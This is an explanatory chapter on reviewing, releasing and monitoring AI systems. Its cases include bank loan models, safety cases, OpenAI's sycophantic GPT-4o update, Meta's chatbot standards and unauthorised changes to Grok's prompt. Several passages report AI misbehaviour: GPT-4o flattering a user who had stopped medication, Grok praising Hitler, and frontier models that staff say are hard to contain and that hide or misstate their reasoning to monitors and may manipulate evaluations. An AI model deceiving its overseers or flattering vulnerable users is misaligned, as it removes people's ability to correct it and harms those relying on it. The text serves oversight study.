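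The validators of a loan model first examine whether its design makes sense, which bankers call conceptual soundness. They might ask whether records from years of low unemployment can predict defaults in a recession. They then compare predictions with results. Suppose the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, so the bank expected 80 defaults, and 140 occurred. If borrowers default independently, the number would rarely go much past 100 by chance. The validators would have to find out whether the model is wrong or whether something like the closure of a local employer made many borrowers default together, and the lending division would have to answer their questions.

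Regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. Its successor, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, still covers conceptual soundness and comparing predictions with outcomes. But according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

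The new guidance does not cover a bank's chatbot, but the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Until the agencies issue further guidance, a bank can voluntarily apply the existing principles to its chatbot. Its validators will find a chatbot harder to check than a loan model, because they can compare a loan model's predictions with actual defaults, but someone has to judge whether each chatbot answer was acceptable.

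### Safety cases

Developers of the most advanced AI models cannot check their predictions of catastrophe against a record of past catastrophes, and they would not want to wait until one exists. Some therefore look to the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to produce and share safety cases.

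In a safety case, the developer argues that its system is safe, and reviewers look for weak steps in the argument. Suppose a company argues that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon because filters block dangerous requests. It reports that skilled testers tried 400 times to get past the filters and failed every time. A reviewer could reply that, at the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, so about 75 of 10,000 real attempts might succeed. She could also ask whether the testers were as persistent as a real attacker, and whether the filters run on all of the model's traffic.

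OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes starting this kind of review earlier, during training. The company thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

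*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure. A colleague of the people who wrote the safety case would write an objection report, looking for flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice.

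The objection report is the most promising part, because one person is assigned to find fault rather than left to volunteer. Its value depends on who writes it, since a teammate of the authors may share their assumptions and need their goodwill on her next project. The individual vetoes also matter, because the two research leaders have more reason than the head of safety to want the run to continue.

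### Anthropic's risk reports

A safety case covers one system or training run. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that assess its systems together. The first, issued in February 2026 under the third version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, evaluates several kinds of catastrophic risk, given what Anthropic's models can do and what safeguards it has in place.

Such a report gives reviewers specific evidence to question. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the part of Anthropic's report about AI systems that speed up AI research. METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it recommended improvements to the company's surveys of how its staff use the models, including a larger sample, different framing and finer response options.

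Periodic reports also go out of date quickly. The August 2026 report covered events up to 15 July. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that this lag would have been acceptable a year earlier but was long by the summer of 2026. A company that relies on such a report when approving a release in September has to check what has changed since July.

One of the later reports disclosed a serious fault in a safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no flagged exchange reached a reviewer.

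Anthropic therefore published its February assessment while the filters were off for all those people. Reviewers who checked only the argument and the filters' test results could have correctly concluded that the filters worked well, yet missed that they were off for some users. To discover this, someone had to send a dangerous request through each route into the model and check whether anything stopped it. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the fault, but the review of a safeguard should include such a test.

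### Meta's chatbot standards

Reuters reported in August 2025 (*Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, carried by Global News) that a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It also allowed a chatbot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false statements about a living person if it added a disclaimer. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

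Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, that Meta had removed them, and that it should never have allowed such conversations. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta left other passages that Reuters had asked about unchanged and declined to share the new version. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Meta had revised the standards only after the report made them public.

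If Stone is right that the passages were a mistake, several departments approved the document without catching it. A lawyer may check whether a rule creates legal liability, and an engineer whether contractors can apply it consistently, so both can honestly approve it without asking whether a chatbot should flirt with a child. The standards also said that they did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, so reviewers were looking for the limit of what Meta would tolerate, and each example may have seemed only slightly worse than the one before.

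The document's length also weakened the review. Suppose four reviewers each independently pick a tenth of the pages at random to read closely. The chance that nobody closely reads a particular page is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With eight reviewers, it is still 43%. Two people who divided the document between them and read all of it would cover every page. Extra signatures can even reduce scrutiny because each reviewer may count on the others, a criticism also made of the three lines model.

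Documents from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general suggest another explanation, that staff noticed a danger but were overruled. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), another Reuters story, reports that Meta's head of child safety policy objected in January 2024 to letting adults create romantic chatbots that played minors. The global head of safety agreed. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg.

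Meta called the state's selection of documents misleading. Stone said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage chatbots for romance. The documents cited in the filing include no messages written by Zuckerberg. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version. Fortune (2026) reports that a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million that March. The case concerned the safety of Meta's platforms more broadly, so the verdict does not establish how the chatbot standards were approved.

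The 2024 dispute was about what the chatbots should do, and it may have involved different people from those who approved the standards. How to prevent a repeat depends on whether anyone noticed the passages. If nobody did, Meta should give each section to a named reader and ask someone who knows about child safety to look for harm to children. If somebody noticed and a manager overruled her, more careful reading would change little, and she would have needed a written objection that the board could see. US Senator Hawley (2025) demanded every draft of the standards in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*. Drafts with the reviewers' comments could show which explanation is right, but a list of the departments that signed cannot.

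## Making and recording the release decision

Reviewers' findings are usually mixed. The bank's new loan model may predict defaults better overall but worse for people under 25, and it may still be untested on the self-employed. Somebody has to use such findings to approve the release, approve it with conditions or reject it, often after the company has announced a launch date. A failed ChatGPT update in 2025 shows that a company can have several kinds of review and still lack a good rule for combining their findings.

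### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, went through before launch:

- offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality
- spot checks, in which experienced staff talk to the model at length (OpenAI informally calls these "vibe checks")
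- safety evaluations, mostly of the harm a malicious user could do, plus the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health
- A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions

Failing a safety evaluation could block a launch. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to follow its progress.

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

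The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style, and some said it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy either, although OpenAI's published rules for how models should behave, the Model Spec, discourage it. OpenAI decided to launch because of the users' reactions.

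The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) collects some of their reports. One user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

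The programmer Willison (2025) praised OpenAI's explanation in a commentary that shares its title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI agrees that it made the wrong call. But the testers had given it little information, since "slightly off" could also describe a harmless change in tone. Whether to launch depended on how often such unease turns out to be justified.

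### What a good user test is worth

Suppose that 5% of a company's updates have a serious fault. Expert testers flag 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones, while 70% of the faulty updates and 90% of the sound ones do well in user tests. Suppose also that the experts are as likely to flag a faulty update that does well in user tests as one that doesn't, and that the same is true of sound updates.

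Of 1,000 updates, 50 are faulty. The updates that the experts flag but users like include 21 faulty ones (50 × 0.6 × 0.7) and 85.5 sound ones (950 × 0.1 × 0.9). An update with this mixed result therefore has a roughly 20% chance of being faulty (21/106.5).

| Experts | User test | Faulty updates per 1,000 | Sound updates per 1,000 | Chance of a fault | Blocking pays if a bad release costs more than |
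|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Poor | 9 | 9.5 | 49% | 1.1 needless delays |
| Flag | Good | 21 | 85.5 | 20% | 4.1 needless delays |
| No flag | Poor | 6 | 85.5 | 7% | 14 needless delays |
| No flag | Good | 14 | 769.5 | 2% | 55 needless delays |

The last column compares the average loss from releasing with the average loss from blocking. If *p* is the chance of a fault, *B* is the loss from a bad release and *D* is the loss from a needless delay, blocking has the lower average loss when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*. When *p* is 20%, *B* has to be more than four times *D*.

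The good user test lowers the chance of a fault only from 24%, based on the expert flag alone, to 20%, because users like most faulty updates too. Approval is even less reassuring when the fault is a tendency to please people. If all the serious faults were of that kind, and 95% of them did well in user tests, a good test would raise the chance slightly, from 24% to 25%.

The result also depends on the independence assumption. Experts may mostly catch obvious faults, which users also dislike. If users liked only half of the faulty updates that experts flagged, the chance that a flagged update with a good test result was faulty would fall to 15%. Delaying it would then be justified only if a bad release did nearly six times as much harm as a needless delay.

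If the figures were anything like these, OpenAI should have held the update back. Delaying a personality change by a week does little harm compared with the lasting harm that bad advice about medication can do. The company could have used that week to find out what the testers had noticed.

### OpenAI's promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and explain known limitations when it announced an update.

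In late July 2025, Georgetown Law could not establish whether OpenAI had done what it promised, because the company had published only high-level summaries and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5, released that August, included results from a sycophancy test, so the company had kept at least part of its promise. It is less clear whether OpenAI would now hold back an update that users like because of a bad test result or a tester's unease. The company could settle this by describing a launch it held back for such a reason.

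Georgetown Law also asked who was accountable for authorising the April update. OpenAI's account explains the decision in detail but does not name anyone who made it.

### Findings that stop a release

A blocking criterion is a test result or finding that stops a release unless a named authority records a reason to override it. To be usable, it has to specify the test, the result that counts as failure and who can override it. For example, a bank could decide that its new loan model will not go live if it wrongly rejects more than 8% of reliable borrowers in any age group, unless the chief risk officer approves the release and records why.

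Expert judgement can also be grounds for blocking a launch. A company could require that, if two testers independently report that something is wrong, it will not launch until somebody has found the cause or run a targeted test. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to investigate before launching its update, even though nobody had used the word "sycophancy".

Companies tend to add release criteria after each incident, and eventually this makes the criteria less effective. Suppose a release must pass 20 independent tests and each wrongly fails 5% of sound releases. Then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of sound releases fail at least one test, and managers learn to sign overrides without much thought. It is better to block releases on only a few criteria and treat the other tests as warnings.

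A required test that nobody ran should normally count as a failure, since otherwise a team could improve its chances of release by skipping a test it might fail. The list of required tests can also be incomplete. The reviewers of the GPT-4o update had no result for sycophancy, but this did not look like a gap because their list did not include a test for it. Comparing the list with the Model Spec would have revealed the omission.

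Release decisions are harder when test results are ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the models pose little risk. But passing them does not establish that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in the meantime. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Both companies acted on a danger they could not rule out, as they should have when the possible harm was severe.

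### Putting dissent and overrides in writing

Anyone who overrides a blocking criterion should record the failed test, the reason for going ahead, any conditions, and the date the exception expires. Reviewers who disagree should write down their objections before the decision, so that the decision-maker has to read them. Asking these reviewers for a prediction helps, because "Users will complain about flattery within a week" is easier to act on than "slightly off", and the company can later check who was right.

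Written records would also have prevented some of the disputes about OpenAI's early releases. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Altman told a colleague the legal team had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the board's review. OpenAI's lead counsel denied it. If exemptions had required a signature, the records would have shown whether one had been given.

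The same model came up at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance paid by Musk's side, testified that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming the lawyer's facts, so his testimony is not evidence for them. His principle is still a good one, because a company that judges its decisions only by their results will learn from a lucky release that it can skip reviews.

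Directors need to see the record themselves. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told a meeting of OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that the joint committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. If every approval had come with a signed record, she could have checked the claim the same day.

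### Limited release and withdrawal

A company can release a system partially by giving it to only a few users, switching off its riskiest functions, or both. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but to limit the strongest cyber capabilities at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

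Small trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 20,000 and the company tries the system on 10,000 people. The chance that it harms none of them is 0.99995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. If 500 million people then use the system, it seriously harms about 25,000. Trusted testers may also be unusually careful or skilled, so their results may not show how the system would affect a lonely teenager. The company should therefore decide in advance which results would justify expanding the trial and which would end it, so that the trial doesn't grow simply because nothing dramatic has happened.

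Limited release is safer if the company can take the system back. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o within about a day because it still had a working copy. It had also prepared a fallback for the model's original launch in May 2024. An OpenAI representative quoted in the Sun Journal said the company had agreed to launch an earlier version, which its safety team had already tested, if evaluations of the final one turned up anything alarming. The safety team also held practice runs before the model was ready.

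An untested fallback may fail when it is needed, so operators should rehearse the switch and time it before launch. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, cannot undo the release, because it cannot recall the copies. It should therefore set stricter blocking criteria and give less weight to a good result from a limited trial.

### Microsoft's Bing test in India

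Calling something a test can also let a company avoid the release decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the joint safety board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

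Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this. He said that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved Microsoft's first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Microsoft later confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The investigation also found that OpenAI had advised against the test.

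OpenAI did not promptly tell its directors about the test. Windows Central reports that one independent director heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended without mentioning the test.

Microsoft has said that under the joint board's process, a model that reaches certain capability thresholds gets a review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Someone at Microsoft may have thought that a trial in one country was neither, but people in India who used Bing were still exposed to the model without knowing it. A company can close this gap by defining release as the first time anyone outside the development team uses a system or is affected by its output. It can enforce this definition technically by giving only the review board the key that lets a new model serve outside users.

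The case also bears on what a review board should do when a team ignores it. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the board had a chance to stop the wider rollout once it learned that a team had skipped its review, and by not acting it taught Microsoft's product teams that skipping a review had no consequences.

### Models that stay inside the company

Under that definition, a model can need a release decision even if no customer ever uses it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, but that Anthropic had no plans to release. Such a model can write faulty code that ends up in the company's next model, or damage systems it can reach from inside the company, even though it cannot give the public dangerous advice.

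Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires its Risk Reports to cover an internal model if the company decides that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The reports must always cover models that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These rules govern reporting, however, and Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, so one may come out long after staff have begun to use a model.

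A company should require approval before each expansion of an internal model's use or permissions. It might first decide whether researchers may run the model in an isolated test environment, then whether ordinary employees may use it, and later whether it may change the code that trains its successor. Each step needs criteria that would block it, a named decision-maker and a way to revoke the model's access quickly. The pressure to skip these decisions is strong because the people asking for access are colleagues, and the model may help all of them work faster.

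### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Criteria fixed in advance are only useful if the company keeps to them when they become inconvenient. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards that each required. It committed the company to pausing or delaying a model's development if the model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards could handle. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this commitment.

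The new policy distinguishes the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The difference is greatest for the most capable models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic thinks developers of such a model should have to make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development and reports on the results. It will follow the stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

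Anthropic's stated reasons are that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. A report by the research organisation RAND, for example, described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of complying, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

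Its main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic cited heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

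In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's old policy with producing stronger safeguards and prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt frameworks. But he thinks Anthropic is now basically replacing hard commitments on releases with arguments that it finds reasonable itself. He says the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

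The disagreement is about whether a pause by one leading company would make the world safer. Anthropic is right that its pause would not stop anyone else, but every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will ever stop. Because pausing hurts a company's own business, it also gives governments and rivals evidence that the company believes its own warnings. The new policy is more honest than a promise that Anthropic expected to break, but it gives outsiders much less assurance, because the company can now comply with it while releasing a model with safeguards that it considers inadequate for the industry as a whole.

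Anthropic announced the change publicly, gave its reasons, and said it was acting before it reached the higher levels and before the situation it feared had arisen. This timing counts in its favour, because a company that rewrites a criterion while a model is being assessed against it deserves more suspicion. Companies can guard against this by applying a relaxed rule only to models whose training starts after the change, and judging any model already under review by the old rule.

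### OpenAI's revised framework

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, the company rated each model's risk with safeguards in place. It could release only models rated medium or below and continue developing only those rated high or below. Under the April 2025 version, the company instead assesses whether a model has reached high or critical capability. Before release, a model with high capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability also needs them during development.

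Georgetown Law lists this revision among the moves that worried safety experts before the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models. Under the old framework, OpenAI could already release a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought its rating down to medium, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But the word "sufficiently" leaves more to judgement than a fixed rating does.

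The revision also removed persuasion, including mass manipulation, from the risks OpenAI tests for under the framework. OpenAI said it would handle this risk through its Model Spec and its usage rules. Nine days later it began rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The removal probably did not cause that failure, because the old category concerned a model's power to change people's beliefs rather than its tendency to agree with them. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and nobody had turned that rule into a test that could stop a launch.

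Like Anthropic, OpenAI allows competition to affect its requirements. It may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the exception resemble an override with written reasons. The exception's weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions.

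Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes a wider pattern of executives fearing that they will lose the lead if they hold back. Astra is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI delayed a flagship model that summer without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. OpenAI's delay suggests that a company can slow down alone for a short time, but it does not show that one could do so for a year.

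### Staff doubts about the strongest models

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared executives would put profits before safety.

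OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model, it said, to allow more security work.

Mills does not name the sources or say how many employees share their view, so the report does not show how common it is. The sources also say that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Anthropic similarly warns in its industry recommendations that highly capable models might manipulate the evidence developers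 use to assess them.

A rule that treats missing evidence as a failure would then apply to many tests that the model appeared to pass. Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, but that would not solve this problem, because each company would have to rely on the same doubtful evidence when giving the models access to its own code, computers and research. In their replies, neither company identifies a finding that would make it withdraw a model from its own staff.

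## Controlling changes and investigating incidents

A release decision approves a system as it is on that day. If the bank's loan model goes live in January, by June it may have a new source of income data, updated vendor software and a lower pass mark, none of which the validators tested. After release, the bank therefore has to control changes, notice when the system goes wrong and find out why.

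### Logs, permissions and second signatures

A log is an automatic record of what a system did and what people did to it. For the loan model, it would hold each score, the model version that produced it and whether an officer overrode it. For each change, it would hold the old and new versions, the names of the people who made and approved the change, and their reason. Without the old version, an investigator can't work out what a change did. The bank should store the log where neither the people it covers nor AI agents that can reach the bank's computers can edit it.

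Permissions determine who can change what. If forty engineers can edit a chatbot's instructions, the company has to trust all forty, and anyone who steals one of their passwords can edit the instructions too. Few of the engineers need that access all the time, so the company can grant it for one task and have it expire the same evening.

Under two-person approval, a change takes effect only after a second person has agreed to it. This guards against honest mistakes and rogue employees, provided that software enforces the rule. If it exists only as a written policy, an engineer can skip it. The second person also has to read the change, and someone who approves sixty changes a day at a minute each probably isn't reading them. In an emergency, one engineer may have to act alone. A company can allow for this with a separate route that alerts a manager at once and sends the change to a reviewer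 the next morning.

### When a change needs a fresh review

For most changes, such as a correction to the wording on a screen, a second signature is enough. A change needs a fresh review if it could undermine the evidence on which somebody approved the system. That usually includes:

- a new model version, or retraining on new data
- a new purpose, or a new group of people affected
- new access, such as the ability to send email or run code
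- new standing instructions that shape all of a chatbot's answers
- the removal of a safeguard, even for a test
- a restart after an incident

People easily overlook the last two, because a test seems temporary and a restart feels like a return to normal.

A bank that buys its model from a vendor may not know when the model has changed. Its contract should require the vendor to announce updates and to let the bank keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

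### Alarms and the off switch

Monitoring needs a threshold, a result at which somebody has to act. The company in the hypothetical chatbot example expects about 20 errors in its daily sample of 20,000 answers, though the number varies by chance.

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubled error rate on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 errors | About eight a year | 96% |
| 35 errors | About one every two years | 81% |

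A company can use both thresholds. The lower one suits a response that takes little effort, such as asking an engineer to look at the errors. The higher one suits a disruptive response, such as switching the chatbot off, and would still detect 96% of doublings in the error rate by the second day.

The engineer on duty needs the authority to switch the system off, tools for doing so that she has tried beforehand, and confidence that nobody will punish her for a false alarm. A rule to pause the system unless someone can show that the alarm is false also helps, because she then doesn't have to prove the danger to a manager who wants to keep it running.

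### The changes to Grok's instructions

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. Its system prompt is written in ordinary English, so one employee can change its behaviour for millions of people by typing a sentence.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. The company reversed it.

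On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said on X the next day that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompt changes. The process therefore relied on employees choosing to follow it, even after the February incident had shown that they might not.

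The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that an update to other code, made at about 11pm on 7 July, had unexpectedly added old instructions to the ones Grok received. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update also made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts.

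By xAI's account, this could happen without anyone breaking the May promise, because extra checks on edits to the prompt do not stop another program from adding instructions afterwards. xAI needed to control the complete text that reached the model, for example with software that compares it with the approved version and blocks it if the two differ. Asking Grok a fixed set of provocative questions after every update might also have revealed the problem before the public found it.

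xAI's update to Grok was active for 16 hours, until about three in the afternoon, although xAI said it noticed the bad answers that morning. A monitoring team should be able to switch a bot off before looking for the cause. The promise to publish prompts did more good, because outsiders could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it then deleted this instruction.

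### When AI writes most of the code

Two-person approval works best when writing a change takes longer than reading it. An AI agent can write code faster than anyone can read it, so reviewers become the bottleneck, which gives managers a reason to let software approve some changes.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure indicates how far AI can work alone, but it does not measure how well people check the work. An engineer who types one line of instructions and never reads the result has steered the change, while a change that AI made unaided would fall in the other 12% even if an engineer checked it carefully.

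The percentage also gives a corrected comment the same weight as a change to who can read customers' data, and it doesn't show the number of changes involved. If a company makes 1,000 changes a day, 12% is 120 changes, but if AI raises the total to 10,000, 12% is 1,200.

A company that approves some changes automatically can have people check a random sample of them. Suppose one change in 200 has a particular fault, such as giving a program more access than it needs, and reviewers sample 5% of automatically approved changes. The chance that a given change is both faulty and sampled is 1/200 × 1/20, or 1 in 4,000. Reviewers will therefore sample their first faulty change after an average of 4,000 changes, by which time about 20 faulty ones have gone live.

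Reviewers may have to wait much longer than the average of 4,000 changes. The chance that they have sampled no faulty change by then is (1 − 1/4,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 12,000 changes it is still about 5%, with about 60 faulty changes live. If reviewers recognise only half the faulty changes they sample, the average wait doubles to 8,000 changes.

The company can shorten the average wait without checking more changes. Suppose a tenth of the changes affect access or monitoring, and these contain half of the faults. For every 1,000 changes, reviewers could check 40 of the 100 sensitive ones and 10 of the other 900. The average wait would fall from 4,000 changes to about 970.

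A reviewer who finds a fault in an AI system's change should search the system's earlier changes for similar faults, because it may well have made the same mistake before. A second AI model can help with the search and can also read every change before approval, though a model from the same family may miss the same faults as the first. No agent should have permission to approve its own changes or edit the tests they must pass.

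### How to investigate an incident

Suppose the bank's loan model begins to refuse nearly everyone in one town. An investigation has six steps, and their order matters.

1. **Contain the harm.** The bank stops using the scores for that town and has loan officers decide by hand.
2. **Preserve the records.** Somebody copies the logs, the model and the relevant messages before anyone repairs anything.
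3. **Establish a timeline.** It should cover what the staff knew and when, as well as what the model did.
4. **Find the organisational causes.** If an engineer mistyped a town's code, the investigators ask why nobody else checked it and why no alarm went off for nine days.
5. **Assign corrections.** Each one has a named owner and a date. "Staff should take more care" is not a correction, because nobody could tell whether it had happened.
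6. **Check that the corrections were made.** Someone other than the owner enters a wrong code on purpose and sees whether the new check stops it.

The first two steps can conflict, because the quickest way to stop a system is often to wipe it. The bank can avoid most of this conflict by continuously copying its logs to a separate place. If it still can't do both, it should stop serious harm first. Investigators should also write down what each person could have known at the time, because early warnings look obvious in hindsight.

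### Near misses, candour and blame

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The wrong town code would have been one if a tester had spotted it the day before launch. Near misses are worth investigating because they are more common than accidents. Suppose a fault must get past three independent checks to cause harm, and each check misses one fault in ten. Of 1,000 faults, the first check stops 900, the second 90 and the third nine, and one causes harm. An organisation that also investigates the nine faults caught only by the last check has ten cases to learn from instead of one.

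Usually only the people who caused or noticed a near miss know about it, and they will keep quiet if they expect punishment. The US aviation scheme that Shneiderman took as a model deals with this by having pilots report to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

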